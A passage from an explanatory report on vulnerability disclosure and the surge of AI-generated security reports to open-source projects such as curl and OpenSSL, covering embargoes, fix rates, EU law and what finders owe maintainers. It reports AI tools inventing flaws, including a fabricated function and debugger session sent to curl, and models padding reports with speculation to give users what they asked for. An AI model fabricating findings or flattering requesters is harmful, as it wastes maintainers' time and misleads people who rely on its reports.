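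Handling a seemingly minor flaw in public is risky because the first rating may be wrong, and a project cannot make a flaw secret again. An attacker may also be able to combine two minor flaws into a serious attack. OpenSSL moved in the opposite direction from curl in June 2026, when it stopped fixing Low-rated issues in public by default. Both choices are defensible, but curl's developers can limit the risk by keeping a report private until they have rated it, and opening it only if they are confident that the flaw is minor.

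### When to publish a proof of concept

Maintainers need a proof of concept immediately, to confirm the flaw and test the fix. Whether anyone else needs one depends on what they would do with it. A company that writes filters to block an attack may need the exploit to test them, but a company that only has to schedule an update does not. Under OpenAI's plan, some organisations would get a working exploit before the release, and others would get only a description of what an attack looks like in their logs.

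After a fix is released, people who run servers also have a good reason to want a working exploit. A Rapid7 researcher told ITPro that many could not tell whether they had installed the PHP fix properly, because version numbers were unreliable and outside scans gave both false positives and false negatives. But they only need a test that detects the flaw without exploiting it. About a third of the PHP2Shell scanning that Fastly recorded was labelled as defensive, with terms such as "non-exploiting", though anyone can put that label in a request.

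The Linux developers have the strictest rule, which forbids finders from posting a reproducer to the public lists if the bug could affect security. This keeps ready-made attacks away from people who could not build their own, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check a fix or learn from the flaw.

Waiting periods of 30 and 45 days lie between these extremes. In the PHP case, a 30-day wait would have ended on 20 November, when more than half of the exposed servers were still vulnerable. A longer wait would not have helped many of them, because their owners were using unsupported versions or had other reasons for not updating. Patching after Heartbleed also levelled off after about two weeks. A delay of a few weeks therefore protects most of the people who will update at all, and each further week protects fewer.

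For some flaws, the fix itself reveals the attack. Anyone who read the fix for wolfSSL's ECCSI flaw could see that the forged signature consisted of two zeros. Delaying the write-up can't keep such an attack secret once the fix is public, so it is important that distributors have the update ready before then.

### Legal duties

Embargoes are usually voluntary. The Linux kernel's security team says in its older guide that it cannot sign confidentiality agreements because it is not a formal body. The law mainly covers attacks and the companies that sell or run the software.

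Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their products once they learn that attackers are actively using it. Manufacturers have 24 hours to send an early warning to the responsible national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. This duty does not apply when a researcher privately reports a flaw that nobody has attacked, and the Act does not require manufacturers to publish the technical details. The Act treats a company that builds an open-source project into a commercial product as a manufacturer, but not volunteers who only contribute code to the project.

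According to Legal 500, laws in the EU, Britain and the United States generally require companies that run vulnerable software to take reasonable precautions to protect their data, and regulators are unlikely to accept a long delay in patching a critical flaw once it is public and a fix is available. If attackers may have reached personal data, the company may also have to notify regulators and the people affected.

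## What finders owe to maintainers

Even a finder who reports a flaw privately and respects the embargo creates work for the maintainers. OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine. Over twelve months, a little over 400 reports led to 43 CVE records, and the maintainers also had to read and answer those that didn't lead to one.

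### Why a wrong report takes as long as a right one

According to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's developers handle a report by verifying the claim, assessing its severity, writing a patch, finding the change that introduced the bug, writing an advisory and discussing all of this with the reporter. If the report is wrong, they can stop after the first step, but that step may take longer. One input that triggers a flaw is enough to confirm it, whereas rejecting a report can mean ruling out every way an attacker might reach the code. OpenSSL also finds that showing a bug can't be exploited is often harder than showing that it can.

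In May 2025, curl received a report of a flaw in its code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept and debugger output. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts how Stenberg spent far too long on it before realising that the supposedly faulty function did not exist and that the debugger session was made up.

A maintainer of the image library ImageMagick needed 30 to 60 minutes just to read and understand one report. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, estimates that handling a report takes hours to days in total, and says that better reports take longer. If OpenSSL spent only four hours on each of 70 reports a month, it would need 280 hours, nearly two people's full-time work. The true figure may be lower, since some of the 70 messages are only enquiries.

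The same slides quote a calculation by Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them would cost $128,000 at half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, so each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to check. The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast Security sells security software, but the ratio is so large that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion. A finder who pays only for the scan has little reason to limit how many findings they report, because someone else pays for the checking.

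The 43 CVE records measure OpenSSL's workload better than they measure the quality of the reports. For example, six parties reported one of the April flaws, and their reports led to one record. Other reports probably led to ordinary bug fixes without CVE records.

### curl: from invented flaws to too many real ones

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, through the platform HackerOne. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By the time the programme ended, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

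In the early years, more than 15% of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in whatever a chatbot told them. The developers tried several remedies, according to Brockmeier. They added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but reporters answered honestly three or four times and then stopped admitting it. They banned people, but those people could open new accounts the next day. They also ridiculed bad reports in public, which helped a little.

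In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reported that some described real bugs, but that none of the seven, nor any of the 13 others curl had received that year, described a vulnerability. curl ended its rewards on 31 January and moved its reporting to GitHub. A month later it returned to HackerOne, partly because GitHub emailed the full text of secret reports, but it did not bring back the rewards.

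Money was probably only part of the problem. HackerOne's figures showed a sharp rise in reports to curl, but not to other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. At a conference in February, someone from a project that had never paid for reports told Stenberg that the number it received had increased by 600%.

By spring, the invalid reports had almost disappeared and good ones had taken their place. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, says the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15 to 16%. Stenberg thinks the main reason was better tools rather than the end of the bounty, because many other projects saw the same change, and maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Better tools presumably also explain the improvement at projects that hadn't changed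 their rewards.

The number of reports kept rising. In May, curl received more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For several days in October it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. By mid-November, the developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had paid for in nearly seven years.

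The accurate reports were harder for the maintainers to handle than the invalid ones had been. They could close an invented report and ban its sender, but an accurate one needs a fix and perhaps an advisory. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the advice to ignore reports made with AI, because the flaws are real and users would stay exposed. Some of curl's developers also sell support and have promised their customers secure releases. Refusing to deal with only the most trivial vulnerabilities would not work either, because the CVE system has an appeals process and someone else could issue the record.

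In October, Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the main maintainers were overloaded. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. Larger projects like curl at least have several people to share the work. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quoted the maintainer of a smaller project, Trickster, who was praying not to become the next target.

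### Which reports lead to fixes

Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports maintainers had fixed, grouped by who sent them and how. The table leaves out older programmes. FuzzingBrain is another AI system, and Patch the Planet is a programme that uses AI to search open-source projects and also sends fixes.

| Source of the reports | Date | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
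| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, checked by an outside firm | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, through HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

In Anthropic's two rows, vulnerabilities that had an outside check were five times as likely to be fixed. Lbath and colleagues warn against concluding from this kind of comparison that the check caused the difference, because the groups also differ in other ways.

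The shares include reports that maintainers had only just received. The number of Anthropic's reports tripled between May and November, so many of them were new. If Anthropic sent most of the direct reports in the autumn, the 5% could still rise a lot. Big Sleep has been reporting flaws since 2024, so maintainers have probably had longer to deal with most of its reports.

Maintainers usually fix the most severe flaws first. If the outside firms started with the findings that looked most serious, a larger share of the findings they checked would be fixed even if the check made no difference.

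**Validity.** The direct reports probably contain more false alarms, which nobody would fix, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 165 fixes would make up a quarter of the valid direct reports only if about 660 of the 3,216, or one in five, were valid. The firms confirmed more than 90% of the findings they checked, so the unchecked ones would have to contain far more false alarms.

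The projects also differ, as does the meaning of "fixed". Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the fix is in a release, whereas Patch the Planet seems to count it once maintainers have merged the fix into their code. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, maintainers had fixed 55 of 99 flaws by 15 November, but only 14 of the fixes were in a release. The share fixed was therefore 56% if merged fixes count, and 14% if only released fixes do.

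A finder can also get a high share of its reports fixed by sending very few. Anthropic's reports led to 629 fixes and Big Sleep's to 82, so Anthropic did more for the security of open-source software by this measure. But Anthropic also left maintainers with about 4,460 unfixed reports, while Big Sleep left five. A finder should publish both the number of fixes and the number of unfixed reports.

### Confirm findings before sending them

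The least controversial duty is to check a finding before reporting it. According to Bourzikas of Cloudflare, quoted in CyberScoop, models make this necessary because they tend to produce what the user asked for, so their reports are full of speculation about what an attacker might do. Bourzikas considers such speculation reasonable for exploring code but "ruinous" for a triage queue, because a person has to dismiss every speculative finding.

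The GitHub and Microsoft pilot, Codename MDASH, checked its findings most thoroughly. A Microsoft model scanned six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Wolf and Cochran write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) that this process reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports.

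That is an average of 16 or 17 reports per project, which a small team can handle. The 55 fixes are encouraging, but the pilot had no comparison group. All six projects had received money from a GitHub fund, so their maintainers may have had more time than most. If the researchers removed real but minor flaws along with the false alarms, they reduced the maintainers' work partly by leaving bugs unreported.

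The main objection to checking every finding is the delay. A model can produce findings much faster than experts can review them, and users remain exposed while a real flaw awaits review. Some maintainers have therefore asked Anthropic for unreviewed findings. They know their own code and can often judge a finding faster than an outside firm.

curl asked for such findings too, when it joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Most of the 45 supposed vulnerabilities it received were real bugs without much effect on security, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if future findings were as trivial. An outside check might not have helped much here, since reviewers can confirm that a bug exists without knowing where the project draws the line between a bug and a vulnerability.

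Finders should send maintainers only confirmed findings, unless a maintainer has asked for unchecked ones, which should be clearly labeled. A person who understands the report should be available to answer questions, so that maintainers don't end up talking to someone who pastes their questions into a chatbot. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, because AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines. Writing that explanation takes the finder a few minutes, and the maintainer can't do it for them.

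### Remove duplicates

A finder can remove duplicates from its own results and search a project's public bug tracker before sending anything. This is worth doing, since Anthropic later found that many of its reports duplicated each other. But most duplicates come from different people running similar tools, as the Linux developers found. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported several days in a row.

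No single finder can prevent duplicate reports, because other people's reports are private. A shared database would let finders check whether someone had already reported a flaw, but one leak could expose every unfixed flaw in it. Publishing minor reports, as curl now does, lets anyone look up what others have found without a secret database, although attackers can read the reports too.

A finder who learns that someone else has already reported a flaw has no reason to send the maintainers hundreds of lines about it. A one-line message is enough to warn them that other people can find the flaw.

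### Attach a tested fix

In 2025, FFmpeg's developers argued publicly with Google about who should fix the bugs that Google's AI finds. The AI, Big Sleep, had found a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from 1990s LucasArts games. The developers fixed it, but objected that one of the world's richest companies was using AI to search volunteers' code and leaving them to fix it. They wanted Google to send patches or money. Google's 90-day disclosure deadline, and its new practice of announcing that it has reported a bug within a week of doing so, added to the pressure on them.

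Google was right to report the flaw, because an attacker can send someone a malicious file in that format even if nobody plays the games any more. But the maintainers also had a point, because a company that can afford to search for such flaws on a large scale can also afford to help fix them, and it has more reason to help if it uses the software itself.

A patch helps some projects more than others. A maintainer of Netty, one of the projects in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, said that the bottleneck was now the maintainers' limited time to fix flaws, rather than finding them. At curl, by contrast, the fix is usually quick once the developers have confirmed the flaw, so a clear explanation saves them more time than a patch would.

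A bad patch creates more work. Stenberg said in February that the patches AI tools proposed were never good. By November he was less negative about OSS Scanner's patches. Some were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the problem and write the fix.

Other results are better. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers merged all the fixes that one agent had adapted for older versions, and that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from a programme called Patch the Planet. The 69% probably understates how good those patches are. An earlier count by Trail of Bits gives the same percentage, with 466 fixes merged and 213 still open, so the remaining 31% were waiting for a decision. The count does not show how many patches maintainers had rejected.

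A finder should test a patch by running the proof of concept before and after the change, along with the project's existing tests. A patch can pass these tests and still leave a similar attack possible, so the maintainers still have to understand the change. They may also prefer to write the fix themselves. It is reasonable to expect a company that sends hundreds of reports to offer patches, but too much to demand this of everyone, since a student who finds one serious flaw and can't fix it should still report it.

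### Agree on a pace

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, because even good reports pile up when they arrive faster than a team can handle them. If curl's developers received ten reports a day and spent two hours on each, they would have 20 hours of work every day.

The curl project has people working on it full time and had asked for OSS Scanner's findings. OSS Scanner sent its 45 findings in one email, and Stenberg entered them into the public bug tracker over several days to make it easier for the team. Thirteen days after the email, the developers had reached a verdict on all 45 but had not yet fixed eleven of the bugs, and they had not looked at 23 more that the scanner had classified as ordinary.

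Deadlines make large batches of reports harder for maintainers to handle. If a finder sends 45 reports on the same day and gives the maintainers 90 days for each, they have to finish one every two days on top of their other work. The deadline is meant to stop companies from ignoring a flaw, but here it puts pressure on volunteers who are late only because they received too many reports. For minor flaws, the finder should start the 90 days only when the maintainers are ready to work on them.

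The case for reporting serious flaws immediately is strong, because delaying a report doesn't make the flaw less dangerous. Someone else may find it, and a finder who holds back hundreds of reports becomes an attractive target for thieves. The case is weaker for minor flaws, because a report that nobody has time to read doesn't protect users either. The finder can tell the maintainers how many findings are waiting and how severe they seem, and let them choose the order.

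An agreement binds only the finder who makes it, though. curl's reports come from many people, so its developers would have been overloaded in October even if Anthropic had sent nothing. The developers have set some limits themselves, taking a break from vulnerability reports in July and, since October, allowing each contributor only two open code changes at a time.

### Pay for the work

Stenberg would like more companies that use curl to pay for support contracts, so that the project can employ more developers. In *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026, he thanked two new sponsors, Automattic and CodeRabbit, for giving $1,000 a month each. Their combined $24,000 a year is much less than a developer's salary. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that invests in open-source software, has supported OpenSSL.

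What the money pays for matters, because rewards for reports encourage people to send more, and maintainers need fewer or better ones. Google suspended its open-source reward programme in October 2026. Ending rewards probably won't stop the reports, since curl received far more good ones after it stopped paying. Lbath and colleagues recommend spending more on review, patches and fixes for older versions than on further findings. Their recommendation follows from the low fix rates, though nobody has tested whether such spending works.

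People have also suggested charging reporters a small fee. Stenberg opposes this because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would put off some people with real flaws to report.

Maintainers may feel obliged to accept a finder's reports, or rate them as more severe, if the finder pays them directly. A foundation that distributes the money without regard to individual reports would reduce this conflict of interest. Even with funding, people need time to develop expertise. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, another encryption library, will stop working on it in April 2027. They don't appear to have blamed AI reports. In *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026, Stenberg doubts that a new team with the necessary skills will turn up before they leave.

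Finders and the companies that build products on a library should both pay its maintainers. The companies benefit from every fix, even if they never search for flaws. A finder that sends hundreds of reports and advertises the total also benefits from the maintainers' work, because their acceptance of the reports makes the findings credible.

### Shared schemes and their results

Several organisations set up shared schemes in the summer of 2026 to handle the growing number of reports. Infosecurity Magazine describes the most important ones:

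- Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced at the end of June, is meant to collect findings from many sources. It plans a shared response team for open-source libraries and a standard process for disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI are among its partners.
- Gold Eagle, a US government programme from July, is supposed to become a clearinghouse, a central office that receives flaws and coordinates their repair. It covers open-source software and companies that run critical infrastructure.
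- Athena, run by Chainguard, pools flaws that its members have found. Chainguard fixes them privately and gives members the corrected versions before the flaws become public.

Akrites and Gold Eagle could remove duplicate reports from different finders, which no finder can do alone, and could control how many reports a project receives at once. Both list famous partners, but so far there is little public evidence that they do either of these things. Neither appears to have published how many reports it has passed on or how many flaws maintainers have fixed as a result. They are only a few months old, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that they have failed.

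Chainguard said in early July that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. "Processed" could mean anything from storing a finding to releasing a fix, so the figure is weak evidence of how much safer the software has become. Athena's design may also be unfair, because it protects its members first while other users of the same free software wait until the flaw is public and the project has a fix.

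Patch the Planet has the best public record of these schemes. In the earlier count, it had sent 2,036 reports to 70 projects, and 1,357 of them (67%) were confirmed. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, about a third of the confirmed flaws. By November, it had sent 82 more reports and maintainers had merged 40 more fixes, so 24% of all its reports had led to a merged fix. That share is no better than the one for Anthropic's reviewed reports, even though Patch the Planet also supplies patches. However, the two programmes chose different projects and count fixes differently.

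Its figures show that about half of the confirmed flaws had no proposed fix yet, and roughly another sixth had one waiting for a maintainer to merge it. More engineers could write the missing fixes, but only people the project trusts can merge them. A scheme that adds patches without also supporting these people will eventually just shift the backlog from writing fixes to merging them.
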